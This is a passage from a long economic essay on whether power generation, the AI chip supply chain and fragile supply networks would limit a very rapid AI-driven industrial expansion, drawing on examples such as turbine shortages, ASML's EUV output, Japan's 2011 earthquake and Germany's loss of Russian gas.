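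New projects and repairs also compete for the same roughly 127,000 line workers, and for the times when operators can safely switch equipment off. The missed service at North Hyde shows how easily maintenance gets postponed. The conflict is worst at the start of a boom. A grid with 1,000 transformers needs only about 25 replacements a year, but doubling the grid in a year would require 1,000 new ones.

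Poor maintenance can be deadly even when the neglected part is simple. On 8 November 2018, a worn metal hook about a century old broke on a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) transmission tower in northern California and dropped a live line. The resulting Camp Fire killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. Local prosecutors found that the company had inspected the line too rarely and too superficially, and had left badly worn hardware in place. A hook is easy to make, so a shortage of equipment doesn't explain the failure. Robots or drones that inspected every tower might have found the wear, but the company would still have had to act on it.

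### How much faster China builds

China's generating capacity grew by about 540 GW in 2025, or 16%, according to its National Energy Administration. The United States added about 53 GW, or 4% of its existing capacity. American developers planned to add 86 GW in 2026, much of it solar panels and batteries, according to Energy Storage Wire.

At 16% a year, China's generating capacity would double in less than five years. Its electricity use grew by only 5%, much more slowly than in the 2004–07 boom, and would take 14 years to double at that rate. Most of the new capacity was solar and wind, which produce far less electricity per gigawatt than a plant that runs day and night. Still, China shows that a large country can expand its generating capacity at about half the explosive rate without full automation.

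The turbine shortage barely affects China, where gas supplied 3.2% of electricity in 2025 and Luckow expects it to supply only 3.8% in 2035. This is strong evidence that today's five-year wait for turbines limits gas power, not electricity supply as a whole. The shortage affects countries that rely on gas more. IEEFA's *Global gas turbine shortages set to increase delays and costs* (2025) reports that manufacturers were telling developers in Vietnam and the Philippines to plan at least seven years ahead.

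### Ways around the queue

Some developers build power plants next to their data centres so they can start before the grid connection is ready. Environmental lawyers counted 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis in 2025, totalling about 420 megawatts. The county later issued a permit for 15 of them. Small turbines like these, under 100 megawatts, made up 70% of the units sold worldwide in 2025. Other developers have turned to used turbines, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity*, or to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. Bloom Energy, the best-known supplier of fuel cells, planned to reach a production capacity of 2 gigawatts a year by the end of 2026.

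On-site power plants avoid the wait for a grid connection but not the wait for equipment. They also tend to be less efficient than large plants, and they need their own spare capacity because there may be no grid to fall back on during maintenance.

Batteries and customers who can cut their use when demand is high allow the existing grid to serve more demand. Power lines and plants are built for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, so they have spare capacity for most of the year. American developers planned to add about 24 GW of batteries in 2026, which can charge when demand is low and discharge when it is high. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that the United States could supply 76 GW of new demand without more power plants if the new customers cut their yearly use by 0.25%, equivalent to switching off completely for 22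 hours a year.

The estimate accounts for the capacity of power plants but not of local lines, so the real gain may be smaller. The gain also comes only once. An extra 76 GW is about a tenth of the country's peak demand. That would cover nearly four years of growth at 2.5% a year, but only seven weeks in an economy that doubles annually. Flexible demand could therefore shorten the delay before a boom but would hardly affect its speed.

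### Permits, votes and trade rules

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states that would restrict construction. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

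Siemens Energy's executives told analysts that the midterm elections were unlikely to slow turbine orders from data centres, according to Penrod. The company has an interest in saying so because it sells the turbines, but the claim is reasonable. A developer who loses a vote in one town can often build in another, and 41 measures can't close most of the country's thousands of towns and counties to data centres. Statewide bans would be more serious, as would similar votes against power lines, since one county can delay a line that crosses twenty.

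National governments also create obstacles. Kizhakedath (2026) reports in *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market* that new American restrictions on foreign-made grid equipment could disrupt a trade worth more than $22 billion since 2025. Tariffs on steel and copper also make domestic transformers more expensive. Governments may have security reasons for such rules, but they could lift them in a day, while a blade foundry takes far longer to build. Better robots would not shorten a permit dispute. In a boom that doubled everything else, permits could easily become the slowest part of the chain, at least in countries where residents can block projects.

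### How to tell a queue from a limit

Waits for small transformers, known as distribution transformers, rose above 100 weeks in 2023 but have since fallen, according to CWIEME Berlin, an industry trade fair. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* explains that part of the drop came from utilities having stockpiled one common type, so increased production was not the only cause.

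Waiting times alone would be a poor test of whether the shortage of turbines and large transformers is temporary, because they would also fall if AI companies cancelled their orders. The number of gigawatts that factories ship each year is more informative. If shipments rose by half or more by 2030 and waits fell to a year or two while demand stayed strong, the present shortage would have been a temporary backlog. If the new factories opened but stood partly idle for lack of blades, core steel or trained workers, the limit would lie further up the supply chain and probably last longer.

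If finished turbines sat in storage while developers waited for permits, or if American waits stayed long while China kept expanding its capacity by 15% a year or more, that would point to politics rather than physical limits. If transformer failures and the hours equipment spends out of service both rose, even at utilities with plenty of money for repairs, the competition between new construction and maintenance would be a real brake on growth.

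## How fast chip production can be expanded and kept working

Data centres need chips as well as power, and robots need chips too. The supply chain for AI chips may be the most intricate in the world, and at several points it depends on a single company. If it can keep doubling, most other industries probably can as well. Some stages have roughly doubled every year recently, but the number of lithography machines, which are at the start of the chain, is growing much more slowly.

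### Making an AI chip

An AI chip starts as quartz, which refiners turn into silicon with less than one foreign atom in a billion. Other companies melt the silicon, grow it into a single crystal and slice it into wafers, which are discs 30 centimetres across. A chip factory then builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer, in more than a thousand steps that take about three months.

For each layer of a chip, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned stencil called a mask, or reflects light off it, to project the pattern onto a light-sensitive coating called photoresist. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The machine makes this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, and guides it with exceptionally smooth mirrors because lenses would absorb it. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Reuters reported in December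 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that had not yet made a working chip.

The logic chip, which does the calculations, needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply it with data quickly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced logic chips, mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a form of advanced packaging it calls CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that logic fabrication happens about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and packaging about 8 weeks before. Other companies then install the chips in servers.

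| Step | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco, about half the market |
| Photoresist for EUV | A few Japanese companies |
| Inspecting masks with EUV light | Lasertec only |
| EUV machines | ASML only |
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss only |
| Advanced logic chips | TSMC, about 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Advanced packaging for AI chips | TSMC, nearly all |
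| Server assembly | Many companies |

### Lithography, packaging and memory

ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments* (2026). In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it had capacity for about 65 machines of the standard model that year. It planned to increase that capacity by 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Together, these increases would raise capacity to about 110 machines a year.

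Nordqvist (2026) reports in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that by October, ASML's planned output was set to fall short of customers' forecasts for both years, and some customers were already interested in machines for 2029 and 2030. These forecasts are not firm orders, and buyers may exaggerate their needs during a shortage. But ASML has been a bottleneck before. In the Covid-era boom, when a lack of chips also stopped car factories, it could meet only about half of demand, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*.

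Much of ASML's planned increase in EUV machine output comes from using existing space better. TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that ASML is cutting the time a machine spends in its clean rooms from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16. That alone would let the same rooms produce about 40% more machines. ASML is also shortening its tests and converting research space to production. These changes raise output quickly, but ASML can't repeat them every year, and Zeiss has to increase its mirror supply at the same pace.

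When yearly output rises by 30%, the world's stock of EUV lithography machines grows by a smaller percentage. ASML had sold roughly 300 of them by the end of 2025, so 65 more add about a fifth. On ASML's plans, the stock would grow by a little over 20% a year and double in about three and a half years. Newer machines and upgraded older ones print more wafers per hour, so capacity will grow faster than the stock, but still far more slowly than doubling every year.

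Packaging has grown much faster. Epoch AI's estimates, which draw on figures from industry analysts, show how many wafers TSMC could package each month:

| End of year | Wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |

That is nearly a fivefold increase in two years, or a doubling every ten or eleven months. It is the best evidence that part of this supply chain can physically double every year. But TSMC started from a small base, and packaging chips takes less specialized equipment than making them. TSMC also saved construction time by buying an old display factory in Tainan in 2024.

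Sales of high-bandwidth memory rose from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, by Micron's estimate, though higher prices may explain part of the increase. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three makers had effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and its EUV machines. Memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

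Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024, memory replaced it in 2025, and Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious one over the next few years. This matches the weak-link argument's prediction that relieving one shortage exposes the next. The packaging shortage eased within about a year, though the memory shortage is taking longer. A series of bottlenecks is still compatible with rapid growth if companies can clear each one in about a year.

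### More chips or better chips

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. It had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip came into wide use. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs of this are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

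A better design can double the computing power of a wafer without anyone building a factory. To test whether the industry can expand physically, it is necessary to count chips, wafers and machines. Three comparisons show how much the mix varies:

| Chips | Period | Growth in computing power | Growth in number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Google chips | Third quarter of 2023 to third quarter of 2024 | 2.6 times | 2.5 times |
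| Leading AI supercomputers | Average year to early 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |
| Google chips sold through Broadcom | Second to third quarter of 2026 | 2 times | 1.65 times |

The top row adds up the chip-by-chip sales estimates from Epoch AI. Nvidia and Google were mostly making more of the same designs that year, so nearly all the growth was in the number of chips. The supercomputer figures come from Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, which summarises an Epoch AI study. At 1.6 times a year, the number of chips in the largest systems doubles every 18 months, but this doesn't measure world production. The Broadcom figures, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, cover a single quarter in which customers also moved to a more powerful chip.

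Chip counts can understate physical growth because each chip uses more material than before. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, about twice as much as its H200. The evidence suggests that AI chip production has recently grown by at least 60% a year, and more than doubled in some years.

Part of that growth came at the expense of other products. The four largest American designers of AI chips used about 11% of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, while phones, computers and network equipment used most of the rest. AI companies can outbid those buyers, but even if they took every wafer, their supply would rise only about ninefold, or just over three doublings. After that, apart from improvements in design, the supply of AI chips could grow no faster than advanced factory capacity. Memory makers are already shifting production towards AI, and TNW notes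 that the resulting shortage is making consumer electronics more expensive.

### Building a chip factory

Exyte, a German company that builds chip factories, puts typical construction times at 19 months in Taiwan, 23 in Singapore and Malaysia, 34 in Europe and 38 in the United States. TSMC's own plants took longer to reach production, because engineers also have to install and adjust the machines, but the order is similar:

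| Plant | Construction began | Production began | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | January 2018 | Spring 2020 | About 27 months |
| Kumamoto, Japan | April 2022 | December 2024 | 32 months |
| Phoenix, Arizona | April 2021 | Late 2024 | About 43 months |

The Tainan plant was the fastest even though it introduced a new manufacturing process. The other two used processes TSMC had already run in Taiwan.

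Builders in Taiwan work day and night, deal with fewer separate permits and have put up many similar plants. TSMC said in 2023 that its Arizona site had too few workers experienced in installing chip equipment, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan. Local unions disputed this and blamed poor management. John VerWey of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that the average time to build a chip factory in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. The technology became more complicated in both places over that time, but construction stayed much faster in Taiwan.

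Under Binder's formula for building time, an industry that could otherwise grow at a continuous rate of 1 a year would double about every 14 months with Exyte's construction time for Taiwan and every 18 months with its time for the United States. This assumes, as Binder does, that the average lag is half the construction time. Slow construction would therefore reduce growth a lot without preventing an explosion. Robots could close part of the gap between American and Taiwanese construction times by working at night and relieving the shortage of installers.

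### Keeping the machines running

An advanced factory can cost $20 billion. If the owner writes that off over five years, it costs about $11 million a day whether or not the factory makes anything, so chipmakers run their plants around the clock. Equipment engineers work in shifts, with others on call. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, has said that a machine that breaks at 1 a.m. gets fixed the next morning in the United States but at 2 a.m. in Taiwan. This is an anecdote, and Chang has an interest in promoting TSMC, but repeated seven-hour delays in fixing a crucial machine would noticeably reduce a plant's output.

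Chipmakers' engineers can't do all the maintenance themselves. Equipment suppliers have the specialised tools, software and spare parts, so they keep their own technicians at large plants. A plant that loses this help, as some Chinese plants did in 2022, soon struggles. Servicing and upgrades brought the supplier ASML €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 28% of its sales. That figure combines repairs and improvements, so it doesn't show whether maintenance is becoming more expensive.

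A chip factory continually uses up parts and materials. Plasma eats away the rings that hold wafers in etching machines, polishing pads wear smooth, and vacuum pumps and filters need regular replacement. In EUV machines, tin from the droplets used to produce light builds up on the nearest mirror until engineers have to clean or replace it. None of these jobs is large, but a delay in any of them can stop a machine that hundreds of others depend on.

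Production faults can be extremely expensive. In January 2019 TSMC found that a batch of photoresist from a supplier contained an unwanted polymer. It had to scrap tens of thousands of wafers and expected to lose about $550 million of revenue that quarter. That June, a 13-minute power cut hit the memory plant that Toshiba Memory and Western Digital shared in Yokkaichi, Japan. Western Digital lost about 6 exabytes of flash memory, enough for six million one-terabyte drives, and the plant took about a month to recover fully. A power cut often ruins wafers that are halfway through a delicate step, and engineers have to check the machines before restarting them.

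These accidents happened years ago, but the process remains vulnerable to similar ones, and rapid expansion could make them more common. New suppliers would deliver chemicals to new factories with inexperienced staff. TSMC sent many of its first Arizona recruits to Taiwan for a year or more of training. If the industry doubled every year, almost half its staff would be in their first year, unless AI systems could do much of the diagnosis and robots could replace the parts.

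### How often AI chips fail

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model in 2024. Meta ran 16,384 H100 chips for 54 days and logged 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. It traced 59% of them to the chips and their memory, which works out to about one problem a year for every ten chips. Many of the chips worked again after a restart, so the share that needed replacing each year would have been far below a tenth.

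Shengkun Cui and colleagues at the University of Illinois (2025) analysed two and a half years of error logs from 1,056 Nvidia chips in a university supercomputer. Memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per chip in H100s as in the older A100s, though other important parts of the hardware were more reliable. The H100s had been in service for a shorter time, so early defects may explain some of the difference. The study estimated that a large system would need about 5% spare capacity to cope with failures.

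ByteDance, which runs more than 200,000 of these chips, reported in 2025 that a three-month training run on 9,600 of them spent 97% of its time doing useful work. Meta had reported just over 90% for Llama 3. ByteDance achieved its 97% mainly by finding faults and restarting quickly, which suggests that good software can keep hardware failures from wasting much time.

Keeping 5% spare capacity would hardly affect growth. The bigger uncertainty is how well chips hold up after four or five years of heavy use. These studies count errors rather than permanent failures, and the newest chips haven't been around long enough to wear out. They also run hotter. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, drew about 300 watts, while a B200 draws about 1,000. Operators could settle the question by publishing how many chips from each year's purchases still work and why they removed the others.

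### Wear, obsolescence and profits

Investors argue about the life of AI chips because it affects reported profits. If a company spends $30,000 on a chip, it records a cost of $5,000 a year if it expects the chip to last six years, and $10,000 a year if it expects three. *Depreciation* (2025), a blog post by one of Nvidia's early employees, collects the main figures in the dispute. Microsoft and Alphabet raised the assumed life of their servers from four years to six in 2022 and 2023. Amazon also went to six, but in 2025 it returned to five for some equipment, which it expected to lower that year's operating profit by $700 million. The short-seller Jim Chanos suspects that Meta's chips are worth using for only two or three years. The Economist calculates that a three-year life would cut the combined market value of five large technology companies by $780 billion.

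The critics are mostly talking about obsolescence. Nvidia now releases a new generation about every year, and each does more work per unit of electricity. According to the blog post, a chip reaches the end of its economic life when the queries it answers earn less than its electricity costs. By that test, chips should last a long time. By Binder's figures, an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.5 kilowatts, which costs about 12 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip rents for around $2.50 an hour. Its rent would have to fall by about 95% before it no longer covered the electricity, or by somewhat less if staff and building costs are included.

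Some chips have stayed in use for a long time. Microsoft began renting out V100s in 2018 and withdrew the main service only in September 2025. Late that year, Google's head of AI infrastructure, Amin Vahdat, said the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were fully occupied. These examples show that chips can last this long, but not how many failed along the way.

A shortage of chips encourages owners to keep old ones, but a shortage of power encourages them to upgrade. If a data centre can't get more electricity, replacing its chips with ones that do three times as much work per watt triples its output. The old chips may still work, and someone with spare power could use them.

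Wear is a bigger problem for physical growth than obsolescence. When a chip wears out, factories have to make another just to maintain computing power, whereas replacing a working chip with a better one increases it. A chip's accounting life reflects both wear and obsolescence, so a two-year accounting life wouldn't mean that half of all chips broke every year.

### Whether chips would hold everything else back

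A commenter on Binder's first post wrote that doubling the production of advanced chips might well be the main bottleneck to doubling physical capital, and that doing it every year with current technology could be difficult. The commenter still thought a fast industrial explosion was likely, but wanted a separate analysis of the chip industry.

Binder replied that chips are a small share of capital and that extra capacity can offset long lead times. Binder was describing an economy that already had the right mix of industries, not today's economy. Binder expected chips' share of capital to stay small even if AI needed far more chips than the model assumed.

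The reader was not convinced, and thought everything depended on whether a huge increase in spending could expand such a complex industry. The reader also thought the bottleneck might appear at the fourth doubling instead of the first.

Binder is right that a small industry can be expensive to expand without slowing the whole economy much. Suppose chipmaking accounts for 3% of all capital but needs three times as much as expected. The economy then needs 6% more capital for the same output, and its growth rate falls by about 6%. Binder's capital figure for chipmaking is probably too low, because it comes from data that average all electronics companies together, and chip factories are unusually expensive.

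But a small share of cost is reassuring only if money can buy more chips. If it can't, buyers bid up the price and the share stops being small, as has happened with memory. Extra capacity can offset a long lead time if somebody orders it early enough. If demand doubles every year and a new factory takes three years to reach full production, chipmakers must start building today for eight times today's demand. Memory makers lost billions of dollars in the 2023 slump, and few would risk building that much unless customers paid in advance. The offers to finance SK Hynix's expansion suggest that some customers would pay in advance.

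The amount of computing that AI workers need matters at least as much. Binder's central estimate is that replacing every American worker would take about ten million H100s. Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, and at that pace it alone could supply enough in five quarters. If AI needed a hundred times as much computing per worker, the top of the range Binder cites, it would take a billion H100s, and chips would almost certainly be a severe bottleneck for years.

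Measuring that computing requirement on real jobs, including physical ones, would therefore do the most to settle the argument. The next most useful figures would be the yearly output of advanced logic and memory, counted in wafers rather than dollars, and the number of EUV machines and mirrors. If ASML were making 200 EUV machines a year by 2029 without longer waits, Binder's claim that spending can overcome lead times would look sound. If customers kept paying in advance but this mainly raised prices, and EUV output still grew by 30% a year or less, the reader's worry about the later doublings would prove justified.

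## How one failure spreads through a supply chain

When a supplier fails, its customers may have to stop work, then their customers, and so on. Failures like these make growth uneven. They may also lower its average rate, depending mainly on how much output the economy loses in each failure and whether it later makes up the loss.

Today's economies usually make up some of the output they lose in a disruption. In standard growth models, the size of the workforce and the state of technology determine long-run output, so a country that loses machines earns unusually high returns on new ones and grows faster for a while. This catch-up growth disappears if machines can copy themselves without diminishing returns. If such an economy stops growing for three months, it stays three months behind permanently. Fragility could therefore do more lasting harm to the growth that Binder describes than to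 growth today, but only if the individual losses are large.

### Hulten's theorem and its limits

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that when an industry in a competitive economy becomes slightly less productive, the productivity of the whole economy falls by that percentage multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. If an industry with sales of 3% of GDP becomes 1% less productive, output falls by 0.03%. For small changes, the effect doesn't depend on how many other industries use the product or how easily they could replace it. David Baqaee explains in the EconomicDynamics Research Agenda (2021), a newsletter for economists, that this result for a while led researchers to pay little attention to the details of supply chains.

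The rule fails for large shocks. American electricity producers and Walmart each have sales of roughly 3% of GDP, but a national blackout would stop nearly everything, whereas Walmart's customers could shop elsewhere if it closed. Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi extended Hulten's theorem by tracking how an industry's sales change as a share of GDP during a shock. When something hard to replace becomes scarce, its price rises so much that buyers spend more on it in total, and each further cut in supply does more damage than the last. Walmart's share would shrink because it is easier to replace.

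*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) illustrates the difference with natural gas, which made up about 1% of German spending before 2022. The paper combines gas with everything else in a constant-elasticity formula and cuts the gas supply by 20%. The other rows apply the same formula to smaller and larger cuts.

| Cut in gas supply | Output lost, elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.05 | Elasticity 0 |
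|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.09% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 20% |
| 40% | 0.5% | 24% | 40% |

The losses at an elasticity of 1 are about what Hulten's rule predicts. At an elasticity of zero, gas is a perfect bottleneck, and its small share of spending does not limit the loss. Even a very slight ability to substitute reduces the loss from a 20% cut by a factor of seven, but it helps much less against a 40% cut.

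Bad shocks reduce output more than good ones raise it, so shocks lower average output even when both kinds are equally common. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that in the United States the average loss from short-run shocks to industries is at least ten times Robert Lucas's 1987 estimate of the cost of business cycles. Lucas's figure was well under 0.1% of consumption, so even ten times that is modest. The effect matters far more in a crisis, and nearly triples the estimated damage from the 1970s oil shocks.

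### Why complex networks can fail abruptly

An Airbus A380 has millions of parts from more than a thousand companies, and many of them are made to order. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, model production of this kind. Each firm needs m different inputs and has n possible suppliers for each. Any link to a supplier works with probability x, since a delivery may be late or a part may not fit. A firm can produce only if, for every input, it has a working link to at least one supplier that can itself produce. If r is the share of suppliers that can produce, then

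share of their customers that can produce = (1 − (1 − xr)^n)^m

The customers sell to firms at the next stage, so applying the formula repeatedly gives the share of firms still producing after any number of stages. With two inputs and two suppliers for each, it gives:

| Chance that a link works | After 5 stages | After 10 stages | After 15 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 90% | 87% | 87% |
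| 80% | 74% | 42% | 0.05% |

Suppose each firm in a long supply chain needs two essential inputs and has two suppliers for each. If the reliability of the links between firms drops from 90% to 85%, the chain loses about a tenth of its output. If it drops to 80%, the chain loses nearly everything. In very long chains, output collapses when reliability falls below about 84%. A third supplier for each input lowers that threshold to about 65%, while a third essential input raises it to about 90%. If each input had only one supplier, even links that worked 99% of the time would leave just 54% of firms producing after five stages.

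Isolated failures hardly matter in this model, because other suppliers fill the gap. The danger comes from small problems that affect every link at once, such as tighter credit, weaker courts or the confusion of the Covid-19 pandemic. A very rapid boom could also weaken every link at once, if most suppliers were new and their staff and machines were untested.

Firms can pay to make their own supply links more reliable, but they ignore the benefit to everyone further along the chain. Elliott and colleagues find that, for a range of costs and profits, firms invest only enough to reach the threshold, where a slight deterioration causes a collapse. A planner who counted all the benefits would never choose that level of investment.

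The model overstates how easily a collapse can happen, because it assumes that a firm produces either normally or not at all, and that it can't run down its stocks or find a new supplier once a link has failed. Nobody has measured how close real supply networks are to the threshold, so the model is more useful for explaining why an economy might seem robust for years and then fail suddenly than for estimating how likely that is.

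### Japan's earthquake and American natural disasters

The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 devastated a part of Japan that produced only 4.6% of the country's output. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced the effects elsewhere using a credit agency's records of who bought from whom, which covered about half of all Japanese firms. They compared firms that had suppliers or customers in the disaster area with firms that had only remote connections to it.

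| Connection to a firm in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Customer | 3.8 |
| Supplier | 3.1 |
| Customer's customer | 2.8 |
| Supplier's supplier | 2.1 |

The damage spread in both directions and weakened only gradually with distance. Carvalho and colleagues used a model fitted to these results to estimate that the disaster lowered Japan's growth by 0.47 percentage points over the following year. They estimate that the loss would have been 0.21 points if the disaster area had had no links to the rest of the country. The 0.47-point estimate is less certain than the comparison between firms, because it depends on the model and because Japan also lost much of its nuclear power after the Fukushima accident. Other economists blame the electricity shortage for the long slump in industry.

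A loss of half a percentage point was most of a year's growth for Japan, which had averaged 0.6% a year over the previous decade. An economy growing at 60% a year, compounded continuously, would grow by that much in three days. But bigger disasters are possible. Carvalho and colleagues estimate a chance of more than 10% over thirty years that an expected earthquake in the Tokai region, one of Japan's manufacturing centres, reduces growth by up to 2.17 points.

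In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) studied thirty years of major natural disasters in the United States. Publicly listed American companies have to name any customer that accounts for more than a tenth of their sales, which reveals many of the links between them. When a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points. Customers lost $2.40 in sales for every dollar of sales their suppliers lost.

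These losses occurred only when the supplier made something hard to replace, which Barrot and Sauvagnat judged from its patents, its research spending and whether similar goods were traded on open markets. The customers' other suppliers also lost sales, since a manufacturer missing one part stops ordering the rest. The customers' sales did not rise above normal afterwards to make up for the lost months. This suggests the losses were permanent for these firms, but not necessarily for the economy, because competitors may have made some of the sales.

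### Cheap chips and magnets

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, carmakers expected a long slump and cancelled orders for chips. Chipmakers sold the capacity to electronics companies, and when car sales recovered, the carmakers had to wait behind them. In early 2021 a winter storm shut chip plants in Texas and a fire damaged one in Japan. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the shortage would reduce that year's car production by 7.7 million and the industry's sales by $210 billion. The chips in a typical car cost only a few hundred dollars, so Hulten's rule would have greatly underestimated the loss.

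Some manufacturers found substitutes within weeks. Tesla rewrote its software to run on chips it could still buy, and General Motors sold trucks without heated seats. But most of the missing chips came from older production lines that few companies wanted to expand, and world car production did not pass its 2019 level until 2023. The slump in car sales early in the pandemic explains part of that delay, but a shortage of cheap parts still held back a large industry for much longer than Binder's economy would take to double.

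In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for several rare-earth metals and the magnets that contain them. China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, which are essential to most compact, powerful electric motors, including those in robots. By May its magnet exports had fallen by about three-quarters from a year earlier. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki stopped making one of its cars. China approved more licences over the summer, and exports had recovered by August.

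The magnet shortage had almost no visible effect on world output, because it was brief and manufacturers had some stocks. It would have been much more serious for an economy trying to double its number of robots that year. It also came from a political decision, so a perfectly automated magnet factory in China would not have prevented it. That October, a dispute between the Dutch and Chinese governments over Nexperia, a maker of simple chips, forced Honda to cut production in North America. Carmakers had clearly not solved the chip supply problem of 2021.

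### Germany without Russian gas

Before 2022, Germany bought 55% of its gas from Russia. Shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, Moll, Schularick and several other economists estimated that a complete cut-off would lower German output by 1–3% in the first year. Studies paid for by trade unions and business groups predicted losses of 6–12%. The head of BASF, the world's largest chemical company, warned of the country's worst crisis since the Second World War, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called the economists' use of mathematical models irresponsible.

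Russia cut gas deliveries to Germany sharply in June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. Germany's economy still grew by nearly 2% that year, though it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its normal consumption. It received extra imports equal to 33% of normal consumption from Norway, the United States and elsewhere. Consumption fell by 20%, which left enough to put more gas into storage. Industry used 26% less and households 17% less.

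Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and paper fell by almost 20%, but other industries hardly slowed. Many managers in the energy-intensive industries had been right that their own equipment could run only on gas. The wider economy had more options, because a company that couldn't make ammonia without cheap gas could import the ammonia. According to a study that Moll and colleagues cite, 300 products accounted for about 90% of industrial gas use, and most of them were easy to buy abroad.

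Moll and colleagues also give a quick way to estimate such losses, which is to multiply the fall in supply by the average of the input's share of spending before and after the shock. They assumed that gas imports would fall by 30% (36% in the logarithmic units the formula uses) and that gas's share of spending would rise from 1.2% to 4.8%. The average share is 3%, so the estimated loss is about 1%. The share did rise about fourfold. Even if it had reached 20%, the formula would have given a loss of less than 4%.

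Moll and colleagues were defending their own forecast, and actual growth doesn't show how the economy would have done if Russian gas had kept flowing. Still, a 12% loss is very hard to reconcile with the record, because the economy would have had to be booming without the cutoff. But GDP understates the cost to households. German real wages fell more in 2022 than in any other year since records began in 1950, as energy prices drove up inflation.

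In *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (2023), the economist Tarek Hassan stresses that the forecast worked because the government let high prices encourage people to save gas. Germany based household subsidies on past gas use, so anyone who used less kept the full saving. With price controls or badly planned rationing, the same shortage could have done far more harm.

Germany could also buy from the rest of the world. European buyers outbid poorer countries for shipments of liquefied gas, and Pakistan had blackouts partly because it could not get enough. If the whole world ran short of something, there would be nobody else to buy it from. The German case is strong evidence that firms adapt better than their managers expect, but weaker evidence about how they would cope with a shortage that affects every country at once.

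### Why time matters more when growth is fast

Firms can adapt to a shortage more easily when they have more time, a pattern economists call the Le Chatelier principle. Over weeks, a firm can do little besides use up its stocks and outbid other buyers. Over months, it can approve a new supplier or adapt a machine, as at least one German glassmaker did when it switched a furnace from gas to oil. Over years, it can build a different kind of factory.

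Stored gas and low summer demand gave Germany time to adapt. Moll and colleagues calculate that even if Russian gas had stopped at the end of March 2022, German storage would still have been about 25% full at the end of the following winter, compared with the actual 65%. German gas demand is about three times as high in winter as in summer, mainly because of household heating, so factories would have had several months to prepare.

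A delay does more damage in an economy that doubles every year than in a slow-growing one. Suppose one supplier in the fast-growing economy stops expanding for six months while it solves a technical problem. By then its customers want 41% more, so it can meet only 71% of demand, as if it had lost nearly a third of its capacity in a slow-growing economy. If its product accounts for 1% of spending and has an elasticity of substitution of 0.05, the shortfall would leave output about 10% lower than it would otherwise have been.

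Fast growth also makes it easier to switch to new designs, because so much of the equipment is less than a year old. If engineers found a way to build motors without rare earths, most machines could have the new motors within about a year. AI might find such designs quickly, but factories would still need time to test the motors and retool. Switching also fails if building the new machines requires the scarce input.

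### How much growth repeated shocks would cost

Suppose an economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.6 a year, close to Binder's main estimate before consumption, and stops growing for three months in every two years. It grows for 21 months out of 24, so

average growth = 0.6 × 21 ÷ 24 = 0.525

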